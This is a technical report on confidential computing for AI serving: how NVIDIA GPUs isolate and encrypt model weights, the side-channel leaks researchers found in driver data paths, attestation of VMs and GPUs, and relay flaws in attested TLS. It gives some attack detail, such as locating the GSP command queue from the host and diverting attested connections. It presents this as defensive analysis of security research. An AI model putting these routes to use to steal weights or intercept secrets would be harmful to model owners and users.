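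Apple also keeps a tamper-evident ledger of all the Google hardware in the system. Where a compromised component could leak user data, attestation must rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so one dishonest or careless vendor is not enough to defeat it. This addresses the problem of an operator vouching for itself better than either Nitro or the first release of Google's own system does. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) confirms that Google and Apple jointly built an open-source version of the host software for this purpose, which an ordinary customer without Apple's bargaining power could hardly demand. Apple said the full set of protections would arrive gradually over a summer preview period.

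Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells Model Vault, which gives each customer a dedicated copy of Cohere's models. Since September 2026, Cohere has offered a version that runs in confidential VMs with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode, at no extra charge. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, quotes a Cohere director as saying that neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can see customers' data, and that every answer comes with an attestation report. Kerner found it unclear whether the attestation check happens once at start-up or for every request. Cohere plans to publish the serving software so that auditors can confirm it does not log or leak data.

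The same hardware can hide weights from a cloud provider, but a promise to keep prompts private does not establish that the weights are safe. If the software is published, an owner who wants to hide the model's design must also keep it out of that software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise making the program inside the TEE a generic loader with no secrets in it, and delivering the encrypted architecture along with the weights.

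### Deployments that protect weights

Weight protection is the selling point when a developer installs its model on a customer's premises. The customer keeps its data in the building, and the developer needs assurance that the customer's administrators will not copy the model. NVIDIA announced at Dell's annual conference that SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, would bring its models to Dell servers on these terms. SpaceX leases out Colossus 1 to others, but in this arrangement its AI business must trust machines that its customers control.

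| Deployment | Who runs the machines | What the promise covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | Google | User data | Launched June 2026, with protections arriving in stages |
| Google Private AI Compute | Google | User data | First release November 2025 |
| Cohere Model Vault, encrypted version | A cloud provider | Customer data | Available since September 2026 |
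| Deepgram voice models, with the security company Fortanix | The customer | Weights and audio | NVIDIA lists it as in use |
| SpaceXAI models on Dell servers | The customer | Weights and customer data | Announced as a future product; NVIDIA's product page now describes it in the present tense |
| Gemini 3.0 on Dell servers (Google Distributed Cloud) | The customer | Model and customer data | In preview when NVIDIA announced it |

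Apple and Google have published designs that outsiders can criticise. There is much less evidence about the deployments that protect weights, and most of it is a few lines from NVIDIA, which sells the hardware.

These deployments are also harder to protect because a customer with the server in its own building can open the case and spend months on an attack. In its container architecture document, NVIDIA promises "absolute IP protection from the host" and lists customers' data centres as a place to deploy valuable weights. But the protection does not cover most physical attacks, so NVIDIA also tells operators in the same document to keep the servers in physically secure data centres. That security does not protect the model from a customer who owns the data centre. A developer who suspects the customer should put on site only models it could bear to lose, or insist on guards and seals that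 the customer does not control.

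## How an NVIDIA GPU isolates and encrypts a workload

NVIDIA publishes only an outline of how its GPUs work internally in confidential mode, and most of the software involved is closed. The fullest independent account is *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), from a team at IBM Research and Ohio State University. The team pieced together the design of the H100 from patents, talks, forum posts and their own experiments. They altered the driver's kernel module, the only open-source part of the system, to record its exchanges with the GPU. They also replaced OpenSSL, the encryption library that NVIDIA's closed software uses, with a modified copy to see when that software encrypted something. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, also by Gu and colleagues, takes the analysis further. Where they could not observe a component, they guessed how it worked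 and labelled the guess. The B200s in the example move data in the same basic way as the H100, although details such as the number of keys may differ.

In this threat model, the attacker controls the host and can therefore overwrite the GPU's firmware, change its settings, or move it from one virtual machine to another.

NVIDIA divides the GPU's memory in two. Most of it, for example 90 per cent, becomes the compute protected region, which the host cannot read or write. This region holds the weights, the prompts and the running program. The rest is open to other devices and holds only encrypted material, such as commands waiting for the GPU.

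### The engines behind confidential mode

Hundreds of small processors on the GPU do the model's arithmetic. Separate engines look after security.

| Engine | Main jobs in confidential mode | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts first and checks the GSP's firmware | Verifies signatures |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Initialises the GPU, manages its resources and agrees keys with the driver | Encrypts and decrypts |
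| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Checks signed commands, receives encrypted data and wipes memory | Decrypts and verifies, but cannot encrypt |
| Copy engines | Move data into and out of the protected region | Encrypt and decrypt |

The GSP communicates only with NVIDIA's kernel-mode driver, which runs in the confidential VM's operating system kernel. SEC2 and the copy engines also receive work from the user-mode driver, which serves applications written for CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform.

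Public sources differ on which engine switches the GPU into confidential mode and produces its attestation report. According to NVIDIA's patents, SEC2 does both, but according to an NVIDIA presentation, the FSP does. Gu and colleagues consider the difference harmless because the owner has to trust both engines anyway.

The copy engines are the main route for data between the protected region and the outside. They can read or write outside the region only with encryption switched on, according to *Hopper Confidential Computing*, a joint talk by NVIDIA and Microsoft (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023). The processors that do the arithmetic can't access anything outside the region, so a faulty or malicious GPU program can't write the weights directly into the host's memory.

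### From reset to session keys

The GPU starts in confidential mode in a fixed order, which Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud set out:

1. The host writes the chosen mode to a small memory chip attached to the GPU, then resets the GPU.
2. The GPU's firmware wipes the memory, the registers and any old keys.
3. The firmware sets up a firewall against the host, and only then switches on the PCIe connection.
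4. The driver in the confidential VM opens a secure session with the GPU and obtains its attestation report.
5. The customer's software, or a remote service, checks the report.
6. The driver allows CUDA programs to use the GPU.

The firewall is in place before PCIe comes on, so the host never has open access. The host can't change the mode later without another reset, which wipes the memory again.

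The untrusted host chooses the mode, but the attestation report records the choice, so the owner can detect a host that left the protection off. The owner also has to watch for a third mode, called devtools, which turns the GPU's performance counters back on for programmers. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud describe the protections as off in this mode, but *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), says that the encryption stays on. Either way, no GPU in devtools mode should receive valuable weights. NVIDIA (2025) says in the release notes for its 580 driver that such a GPU will fail attestation. However, the flag that marks a GPU as ready for work is already set in this mode, so software that checks only the flag would not detect the problem.

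Each stage of the start-up checks that the next stage's firmware is genuine. On boards with a separate security controller made by Microchip, the controller and the FSP's permanent start-up code both check the FSP's firmware. The driver then sends the FSP the first part of the GSP's program, together with a hash, a public key and a signature. If these are correct, the FSP starts the program, which fetches and checks the rest of the GSP's firmware. The GSP then checks and starts SEC2. This last stage happens entirely inside the GPU, so Gu and colleagues can only suppose that it also relies on a signature from NVIDIA.

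A valid signature proves that NVIDIA issued the firmware, but the firmware may still be unsafe, since an old version with a known flaw also has a valid signature. This is one reason the owner also needs the attestation report.

The driver and the GPU must next agree on encryption keys, although every message between them passes through equipment the host controls. They use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices and setting up secure sessions. The driver opens the session and the GSP responds. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the two sides perform a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Each side generates a secret number and sends the other a value calculated from it. Each side then combines its own secret with the value it received, and both get the same result. The host can read both values in transit but cannot work out the result from them.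 It could still try to impersonate the GPU, so the GPU also has to prove its identity with a certificate.

The result of the exchange is a master secret, from which both sides derive 44 session keys on an H100:

- Six keys protect traffic with the GSP. There is one in each direction for commands, one in each direction for memory transfers, and one for each of two kinds of error report.
- Six keys protect traffic to SEC2. User-mode software, kernel-mode software and the memory-wiping service each have a key for encrypting data and a key for signing commands.
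- Thirty-two keys belong to the copy engines. The H100 has eight logical copy engines for this purpose, and each has four keys, because user-mode and kernel-mode software have separate keys for each direction.

With separate keys, the host cannot take a message from one path and pass it off as valid on another.

If the driver unloads, the keys are lost, and the GPU will not open a new session until a reset has wiped its memory. In an operations guide, NVIDIA (2025) therefore tells customers to turn on persistence mode, which keeps the driver loaded when no program is using the GPU. In the example, an accidental unload would require resetting each affected GPU and transferring its 125 GB of weights again.

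### What the host can still read through the firewall

The host still needs some access to the GPU for jobs such as resetting it. A processor controls a PCIe device through windows in the processor's address space. On an H100, a 16 MB window called BAR0 leads to the GPU's control registers, and another window leads to its memory. An administrator can use both freely in normal mode, but in confidential mode the firewall blocks the protected region of memory and hides most of the registers.

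Gu and colleagues tested how many registers the firewall hides, using one H100 in normal mode and another in confidential mode. On each GPU, their program read the whole of BAR0 4 bytes at a time, as an attacker might, making about 4.2 million reads. In normal mode, 7.94 per cent of the reads returned a nonzero value and 80.25 per cent returned an error code. In confidential mode, 99.78 per cent returned zero and 0.19 per cent returned an error code. Only 1,042 reads, or 0.02 per cent, returned a nonzero value, compared with about 333,000 in normal mode. Zeros help the defender more than error codes would, because an attacker cannot tell a hidden register from an unused address.

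The test is good evidence that the firewall hides nearly everything, but it can't show that the remaining fields are harmless, because NVIDIA does not publish what most of its registers do. The program only read the registers, so it did not test which ones the host can still write to. It also could not distinguish a hidden register from a visible one that contained zero. Gu and colleagues want NVIDIA to disclose what the exposed fields do and why the host needs them.

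Other routes into the GPU bypass the main processor. Servers usually contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer for managing the machine remotely. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that in confidential mode the GPU gives this controller only general information about the card's health. The GPU also disables JTAG, a hardware debugging connection, and its performance counters, which could help an attacker infer what a program is doing.

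### How a block of weights reaches the GPU

After the confidential VM decrypts a block of the example model in its private memory, the block takes the following route to the GPU.

The application calls CUDA to copy the block to the GPU. The user-mode driver encrypts it using AES-GCM with the 256-bit key that one copy engine uses for incoming data. The driver puts the resulting ciphertext and a short authentication tag in the staging buffer, where the host can access them but can't read the weights. The copy engine fetches both over PCIe and calculates its own tag from the data it received. If the tags differ, someone has altered the data, and the transfer fails. If they match, the copy engine writes the decrypted block into the protected region.

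Results return by the reverse route under a different key. The copy engine encrypts them and writes the ciphertext to the staging buffer, and the driver decrypts it inside the VM. The weights are normally sent to the GPU only once, when the service starts.

Gu and colleagues could not observe this whole process because the user-mode driver is closed-source. They saw the driver collect the copy engines' keys and call OpenSSL's encryption functions, and they inferred the rest. The talk by Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud describes the same sequence, so the route the weights take is fairly certain.

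Even with encryption, the host could record a valid message and resend it later, which might restore old data or repeat an operation. AES-GCM prevents this by using a second input, a 96-bit number called the initialization vector (IV). The driver and the GPU each keep a counter for every channel and direction, and increase it after each message. The receiver takes the IV from its own counter and ignores any value the sender supplies.

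If the host records the seventh message on a channel and resends it in place of the twelfth, the GPU checks it with the twelfth IV and rejects it because the tag doesn't match. The same check exposes a missing or reordered message, because the two counters no longer match. Changing the IV also makes identical blocks of data encrypt differently, so the host can't spot repeated content.

No two messages may use the same key and IV, so the keys need replacing before the IVs run out. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that NVIDIA's software does this automatically. In August 2025, however, NVIDIA's release notes listed the feature as unsupported on Blackwell GPUs and in the mode that joins eight Hopper GPUs. In that Hopper mode, transfers fail when the IVs run out, and the customer has to restart the VM to get new keys.

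A counter that used all 96 bits of the IV would never run out in practice, so the message counter probably takes up only part of it, and the rest may identify the channel. Channels on the same copy engine share their keys, so they need some way to avoid using the same IV.

NVIDIA also warns that an attacker with privileged access could collect ciphertext made with one key and try to break it. This is unlikely to succeed against a 256-bit key, but an owner whose service runs for months should still plan occasional restarts if the software cannot replace the keys.

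### What leaks from the six data paths

The driver and the GPU exchange commands, error reports and signals that a job has finished, as well as the weights. Gu and colleagues sorted this traffic into six data paths and looked for information the host could read or change.

| Data path | What NVIDIA protects | What remains exposed | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | The contents of commands and replies | Queue addresses, queue positions and message headers | Encrypt these too |
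| Memory transfers through the GSP | The data | Timing that differs between small and large transfers | Make all calls take the same time, or add random variation |
| Memory-fault reports | The reports | A pointer that moves when a fault occurs | None, because the risk is low |
| Unified virtual memory | Most commands, queues and signals | Queue pointers and completion signals for SEC2 | Encrypt these too |
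| Memory wiping | The commands, against alteration | The text of the commands, and completion signals | Stronger protection for the channel |
| CUDA programs and data | Weights, other data and GPU code, as far as the researchers could infer | Nothing identified, but the driver is closed | None |

The command path to the GSP produced the clearest leak. The driver and the GSP keep a command queue and a reply queue in ordinary shared memory, along with a table of the addresses of every page the queues use. The driver encrypts each command but not its header, which includes a sequence number and the number of parts in the message. If a message has more than one part, an observer can use the number of parts to identify the type of command with high accuracy.

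An attacker would first have to find the table in the server's memory, which is easy because the table's first entry is its own address. A program on the host can check each 4,096-byte page until it finds one that begins with its own address. The remaining entries lead to 63 slots for commands and 63 for replies. The researchers confirmed the exposure by reading these structures from the hypervisor.

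The host may also be able to change the positions recorded in the queues. It can't forge a command without the key, but it might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. Gu and colleagues infer this risk from the design, so it is less certain than the leak they observed.

The timing evidence comes from 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GSP during the life of one VM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took roughly the same time, because issuing the command took most of that time. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so a host that watches the queue could distinguish large transfers from small ones. The signal is weak, and it concerns small transfers used to manage the GPU, not the bulk copies that carry weights. Even without timing, the host can see roughly how much data passes through the staging buffer, because AES-GCM does not hide message length.

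Unified virtual memory is harder to protect. It gives the CPU and GPU a single set of addresses and moves pages of data between them as programs need the data, which requires the driver to send the copy engines many small jobs. The driver normally writes these jobs in shared memory and updates a pointer to show that work is waiting, but in confidential mode the job queues are inside the protected region, where the driver can't reach them.

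The driver gets around this by starting with a single channel to SEC2, over which it sends signed but unencrypted commands. SEC2 checks the signatures and sets up 16 pairs of channels inside the protected region. In each pair, one channel decrypts a job and launches it on a copy engine, while the other tracks the job and prepares the pair for the next one. Jobs stay encrypted until they are inside the protected region, and the signals that report their progress are encrypted on the way back.

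The original SEC2 channel is the weak point because its queue pointers and completion signals are in shared memory, unencrypted and unsigned. A hostile host could point SEC2 to a buffer the host controls. SEC2 would still reject any commands without a valid signature, so Gu and colleagues expect only a partial loss of integrity.

Memory wiping also depends on SEC2. When the driver frees GPU memory, it has SEC2 overwrite the area with zeros. The driver divides a large area into chunks and signs a command for each. The host can read these commands but cannot alter them without detection. However, it can alter the signal that a chunk is finished, because SEC2 cannot encrypt what it sends back. The researchers found no explanation for this limitation and want NVIDIA to provide one.

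A false signal might lead the driver to reuse memory that still contains old data. That should matter little in the example, because one owner has all eight GPUs and any leftover data would be their own. A full reset separately wipes a GPU before another customer receives it.

To test memory faults, the team wrote a CUDA program that deliberately caused them. The GSP encrypted every fault report, but the host could see a pointer in BAR0 move whenever a new report arrived. Faults are rare, so this reveals very little.

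The CUDA path matters most to a model owner because it carries the weights, but it also has the least independent evidence. It also carries the GPU's program code, each program's arguments and launch settings, and the queues that hold the work. Gu and colleagues worked out how NVIDIA ought to protect each of these. For instance, they expect SEC2 to fetch the arguments and settings in encrypted form, since the driver can no longer write them directly to the GPU in plaintext. Only NVIDIA can confirm that the closed driver always works this way.

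None of these findings exposed the weights or a session key, but they give a hostile host a partial record of the GPU's activity, which could help someone infer a model's architecture. The researchers did not attempt this. They trace the leaks to older driver code, which NVIDIA wrote on the assumption that the host could be trusted and must now update piece by piece.

Gu and colleagues sent their findings to NVIDIA's product security team and don't mention a reply. They noticed one improvement in newer drivers, which give memory wiping two keys of its own instead of a signing key shared with another SEC2 channel. One of the new keys is still unused, and the researchers think NVIDIA may intend it for encrypting the wiping commands.

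### Weights are unencrypted in the GPU's own memory

After a copy engine decrypts the weights, they remain in the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as plaintext. Gu and colleagues state that NVIDIA does not encrypt this memory and relies on access control alone. The firewall blocks access from the host, and restrictions on each engine prevent the data from leaking out.

The GPU's packaging also protects the workload. An interposer needs a memory socket, and HBM has none, so an attacker would have to open the GPU package and probe the tiny connections inside while the GPU was running. NVIDIA excludes this attack from its threat model because it considers it highly impractical.

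In *CloakLM*, Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) describe the same arrangement in Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. They argue that HBM is left unencrypted because the GPU reads weights from it each time it runs the model, and encryption would slow every access too much.

An attacker who probed the hardware or bypassed the firmware could recover the weights from the GPU's memory, a risk NVIDIA is inclined to dismiss. Ordinary serving software would make the stolen data easy to interpret, because it stores the weights in large continuous blocks, in a predictable order, for as long as the service runs. A program called CloakLM shuffles the weights and scatters them across the GPU's memory, so that a raw copy is hard to reassemble. It is designed to make theft harder but does not guarantee secrecy. An attacker who can find out where the program put each piece can undo the shuffling.

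Data in HBM is plaintext, so it must be erased before the host gives the GPU to another customer. According to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, the GPU locks when the VM and its driver shut down, and stays locked until it is reset. The reset wipes the memory even if the host has switched confidential mode off for the next customer.

The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur describes mechanisms that encrypt data as it enters or leaves the GPU, but none that encrypts the contents of HBM. Some descriptions give the impression that NVIDIA encrypts all GPU memory, including one sentence in the same paper that mentions keys used to "encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories".

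The confusion may also come from NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, which encrypts traffic between the GPU and its memory, according to NVIDIA's release notes. The B200 entry in the same document contains no such statement. The RTX card's memory chips sit outside the GPU package, where an attacker could reach the wiring. The card shows that NVIDIA can encrypt a GPU's memory traffic, but its memory is much slower than the B200's HBM, so it is weak evidence of how much encryption would slow a B200.

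### What changes with Blackwell and later chips

Blackwell handles HBM the same way as before. Its improvements are to the connections around the GPU, including encryption of NVLink traffic between GPUs.

The example server became practical only after a software update. In August 2025, NVIDIA's driver let a confidential VM use only one B200. A customer later reported in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with the 590 driver. NVIDIA's 2026 blog post *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* lists confidential computing across up to eight B200s as supported.

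Blackwell hardware can also work without the staging buffer if the rest of the server supports this. A standard called TDISP lets the confidential VM check a PCIe device and admit it to the trusted environment. The main processor then allows the device to read the VM's private memory directly, and circuits at both ends of the PCIe link encrypt the traffic. Intel calls its processor support for this TDX Connect, and AMD calls its version SEV-TIO. Any PCIe switch between the processor and the GPU must also support the encrypted link.

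Direct access should close several of the leaks in the table above. With a staging buffer, NVIDIA has to find and protect every structure that passes through shared memory, and Gu and colleagues warn that it is easy to miss some. If the GPU could read private memory, the driver could keep its queues and pointers there, where the host can't read them, though the timing signal might remain. However, the VM would have to trust the GPU with its private memory. Under the present design, a GPU with compromised firmware can read only what the driver sends it.

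Software support for direct access has been slow. Gu and colleagues report that, as of the 590 driver, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs still used the staging buffer. Linux gained initial support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, released in February 2026, and its developers plan to add the rest in later versions. The owner of the example model should therefore expect a staging buffer unless the service provider can show that the processor, GPU, firmware and driver all support direct access.

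StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72 racks encrypt data on every bus. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that the platform "protects GPU execution, memory, and register states". That description would fit access control alone, and bus encryption does not cover data stored in HBM. Until NVIDIA states otherwise, a model owner should assume that the weights are plaintext in these GPUs' memory too.

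## Checking the machine before trusting it

Before sending the weights, the model owner uses attestation to check that the hardware is genuine and that its protection is on. In the example, the owner needs nine reports, one on the confidential VM and one from each of the eight B200s.

### The GPU's report

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a different secret, called the device identity key, into fuses on each GPU. Nobody can change it afterwards. The GPU signs reports with a second key pair, the attestation key, which it derives each time it starts by combining the fused secret with measurements of its firmware. Different firmware therefore produces a different attestation key. The GPU certifies the attestation key with the device identity key.

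Gu and colleagues intercepted the certificates and reports on their H100. They describe how the verifier, the program that does the checking, proceeds:

1. It collects a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the certificates for the attestation key and the device identity key. NVIDIA's driver supplies the other three, which belong to the authority that certified the device, the GPU model and NVIDIA's root.
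2. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false one, and checks the signatures along the chain.
3. It asks an NVIDIA online service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
4. It obtains the GPU's report and checks the signature with the attestation key. The report has 64 measurement records, each with a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It also identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card.
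5. It downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those two versions. They come in signed files, which the verifier checks against a second root certificate of its own.
6. It compares every measurement with the allowed values. A single mismatch means that the GPU fails.

A verifier that gets no answer in the third step should also fail the GPU, because the host controls the network and could block the query to hide that NVIDIA has revoked a stolen key. With this rule, however, an outage at NVIDIA would prevent new machines from starting.

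A match in the last step does not show that the firmware is free of flaws, and outsiders cannot inspect most of it.

### The processor's report

On an AMD server, the confidential VM requests a report from the Secure Processor. The Secure Processor signs the report with a key derived from a secret unique to the chip and the firmware version, so a firmware update changes the key. The verifier gets the certificates for this key from AMD.

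Intel's TDX adds a step. The VM first gets a report from the TDX module and passes it to the quoting enclave, a small Intel program that runs in its own protected region on the host, outside the VM. Schambach and colleagues explain that the enclave signs the report and returns it as a "quote", which the VM forwards to the verifier. Intel provides the certificates for checking the quote.

NVIDIA can publish reference values for a GPU because every customer runs the same firmware. The confidential VM runs software the owner chose, so the owner has to supply most of its reference values. The security platform Cocos AI, which runs joint computations in confidential VMs, keeps these values in a policy file. According to *TLS and TEEs*, by Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, the file covers the firmware, bootloader and operating system kernel. It also sets the oldest acceptable firmware version and can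 specify the particular chip.

### One verdict from nine reports

Checking only the VM's report or only the GPU's report is not enough. A genuine GPU in confidential mode could be attached to an ordinary VM, and the host could then copy the weights from the VM's memory, or a sound confidential VM could have a GPU with confidential mode switched off.

The reports must also describe the same server, since a host could combine a good processor report from one machine with good GPU reports from another. Checking the processor first can prevent this. Once its report confirms that the VM is running the owner's software, that software checks the GPUs actually attached to it and protects the traffic with keys it has set up with them.

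Schambach and colleagues' EnclaveX system follows this pattern. A component in the VM's kernel, which the processor's report covers, requests the GPU attestation. The VM then sends both sets of evidence to a central service, which compares them with the user's policy and marks the VM and its GPUs as attested together. The service runs in its own TEE, and users attest it before giving it a policy. In the example, the whole server should fail if one GPU fails attestation, because each GPU receives an eighth of the weights.

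The verifier also has to know that the reports are recent. Otherwise, a host could record a good report, load malicious software and send the old report again. The verifier therefore sends a nonce, a fresh random number, which the chip includes in the signed report, so an old report will contain the wrong number. *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* (Sardar, 2026) points out that the machine under test must not choose the nonce, because it could then generate a report while it was still in a good state and present it after an attack.

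### Who may act as verifier

Any program with the right root certificates and reference values can act as a verifier. NVIDIA's verifier can run inside the confidential VM, but its result for the GPU can't be trusted until a verifier outside the VM has checked the VM itself. The model owner, a chip vendor or an independent company could run that outside verifier. The service provider is a poor choice, because the purpose of the check is to avoid having to trust the provider.

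The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, describes two ways to have a machine's evidence checked. In the background-check model, the machine sends its evidence to the party that holds the secret, and that party has a verifier examine it. In the passport model, the machine sends its evidence directly to the verifier and gets back a signed result to show to others. The passport model requires fewer queries to the verifier, but the result can go out of date, so it needs a short expiry time.

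The owner has to trust whoever does the checking. For this reason, Sardar objects to an IETF proposal to divide the checking between several verifiers. If Intel's service checked the processor and NVIDIA's checked the GPUs, a fault in either service could let a bad server through. The owner in the example would do best to run a single verifier, either outside the service provider's control or in a separate TEE.

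### What a pass proves

If all nine reports pass, the owner knows that genuine chips produced them for this request, that confidential mode is on, that the firmware is on the approved list, and that the VM started from the expected software. This assumes that nobody has stolen a signing key or interfered with writes to the server's memory to forge a report.

Most of these measurements are taken at start-up, so if an intruder exploits a bug in the serving software an hour later, the machine will still pass when the owner repeats the check. Repeating it is still useful because it can show that the vendor has since revoked a certificate or that the firmware is no longer acceptable.

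The measurements also cover only what the designers chose to measure. Before its launch, Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI on WhatsApp messages in AMD confidential VMs with NVIDIA GPUs, had several gaps in what it measured. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes two ways an attacker could compromise a VM without changing its measurements. The attacker could insert environment variables, which are settings a program reads when it starts, or have the hypervisor add ACPI tables, which describe the hardware to the operating system and can contain small programs.

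The audit found 28 problems, eight of which Trail of Bits rated as high severity. One of the eight was that the attestation did not guarantee freshness. Trail of Bits later wrote in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) that Meta had patched the vulnerabilities that undermined the system's privacy. In these cases, Meta's engineers had left inputs unmeasured or omitted checks. The hardware was not at fault, and any team that builds its own system on the same chips can make similar mistakes.

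### Connecting a hash to reviewed code

A measurement only identifies the software, so an auditor has to read the source code for ways it could leak the weights or the prompts. The auditor must then confirm that the running software was built from that code.

With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. An auditor can therefore build the VM image, calculate its measurement and compare it with the one in the attestation. Ordinary builds often differ because the tools add timestamps, file paths or random identifiers. The auditor then has to compare the two binary files and account for every difference, which is slow, and could miss a small malicious change among the harmless ones.

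Outsiders could not reproduce Meta's VM images, which Trail of Bits listed as an obstacle to independent review. Audits also take a lot of work. Trail of Bits spent 12 weeks on Private Processing, and a separate review of the same system by NCC Group (2025) took 115 person-days. Software changes often, so an owner should keep the program inside the TEE small and have an auditor review each change to it.

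Users also need to know which measurements have passed a review. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Apple publishes every production build of Private Cloud Compute in a public log, and users' devices connect only to machines whose measurements match the log. A log needs a way to retire old entries. Trail of Bits found that entries in Meta's log did not expire, so a build could remain acceptable after someone found a flaw in it.

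In the example, the model owner can build the serving software privately and calculate its reference values without publishing any code. The hospital that sends prompts cannot do this, so it needs either the source code or an auditor it trusts. Both must rely on NVIDIA for the GPU's closed firmware.

### When a valid report comes from another machine

A valid report shows that a trustworthy machine exists somewhere. Before sending a secret, the owner or the hospital also has to know that this machine is at the other end of the connection.

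Most secure connections use TLS, the protocol that protects websites. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the client and the server agree on keys. The server presents a certificate that states its name, and signs the handshake with the matching private key. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) proposed putting the attestation evidence inside the certificate, which required no changes to the TLS software. Engineers call this and similar designs attested TLS.

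Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) found in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that none of the attested TLS protocols they analysed verified the server's identity. The attestation evidence describes the software but not the company or data centre running it, so any TEE that runs the same software will pass. An attacker who controls the network can therefore divert the connection to another machine. If the attacker has broken into that machine or stolen its attestation key, the client will send its secrets to the attacker.

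This diversion attack makes the owner's security depend on the weakest TEE anywhere, even if the rented server is secure. According to slides presented at FOSDEM (2026), an open-source software conference, the problem comes from the missing identity certificate and from nobody measuring the hostname. Trail of Bits found a related gap at Meta, where the attestation was not tied to Meta's own machines.

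The client can close this gap by also requiring an ordinary certificate for the server, or by accepting only chips on a list from a reliable source. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that the organisation that runs the machines vouch for each of them. In the example, that organisation is the service provider, so this would help against an outside attacker who diverts the connection, but not against a dishonest provider.

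### Seven bindings that failed

Checking the server's identity does not stop a relay attack, in which an intruder obtains evidence from a genuine machine and presents it to the client as its own. The client accepts the evidence and sends its secrets to the intruder.

To prevent this, the evidence must include a value that ties it to the client's own connection. The VM can put this value in a part of the report reserved for its own data. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (September 2026), Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues tested seven possible values for evidence sent during the handshake. All seven failed when checked with ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks.

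| Value in the evidence | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| Random number from the client's first TLS message | Meta's Private Processing, earlier design |
| Separate nonce for attestation | No named system |
| "Early exporter", a value calculated from the client's first message | No named system |
| Server's public key | No named system |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No named system |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Cocos AI 0.8.2, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's updated specification |
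| Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | An IETF draft |

Four of these values don't include the server's public key, so an intruder can forward the client's first message to the genuine machine, receive matching evidence and present it to the client with the intruder's own key.

The other three include the server's public key, so the intruder also needs the matching private key. *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, a July talk by Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), gave two ways this key could be exposed. Someone might load it into the VM from outside, where others can access it, or a bug in the code might leak it. Poor random numbers could also make the key predictable. The September draft cites a flaw that could cause some AMD Zen 5 processors to return insufficiently random values while indicating success.

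The timing of the handshake causes a more basic problem. The key that protects the client's data depends on every handshake message up to the server's last one, including the certificate that contains the evidence. The evidence therefore cannot include a value derived from that key. Sardar and colleagues conclude that evidence sent during the handshake can at best be tied to an earlier key, which encrypts only the client's closing handshake message.

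### How vendors and the IETF responded

The main vulnerability, CVE-2026-33697, has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* (2026), it affects Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel processors. Sardar and colleagues first reported the problem to a vendor in October 2025, and the entry appeared in March 2026.

Cocos AI's developers accepted the finding. Miladinovic and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence was not cryptographically tied to the TLS session, but pointed out that an attacker must first extract the private key from the TEE. Two of them, Oina and Miladinovic, later wrote *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, which announced a new design that ties the evidence to the handshake key. Sardar and colleagues consider that key insufficient because it does not protect the client's data. In August 2026,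 Cocos AI published two more advisories, each scored 9.1. One concerned a check on AMD machines that could accept evidence even when the binding value field was empty.

Other developers responded. The Confidential Computing Consortium's project archived its code in July, and Edgeless Systems published an advisory on relay attacks the same month. Privasys, another vendor, published several advisories in September and moved two of its software libraries to a different method. Sardar and colleagues still listed Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable in their September draft. Meta updated its white paper, *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), in October 2026.

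Cocos AI's point about the private key is fair, since an attacker who can read a TEE's memory can often take the secrets directly. But a bug may leak a TLS key and little else, and attestation then gives no further protection. Sardar and colleagues go further and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing, partly because its score of 7.5 is higher than those of several hardware attacks. That comparison is weak evidence, because two of the physical attacks on their list have no score.

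Sardar and colleagues recommend attestation after the TLS handshake. The client and server first set up an ordinary TLS connection, and each derives a value from the connection's secret keys. The client then sends a nonce, and the server returns evidence containing both the nonce and the derived value. An intruder in the middle has two connections with different values, so evidence from one does not match the other. The client must hold back its secrets until it has verified the evidence. In April, Sardar knew of no attacks on the method, though a formal proof was still under way.

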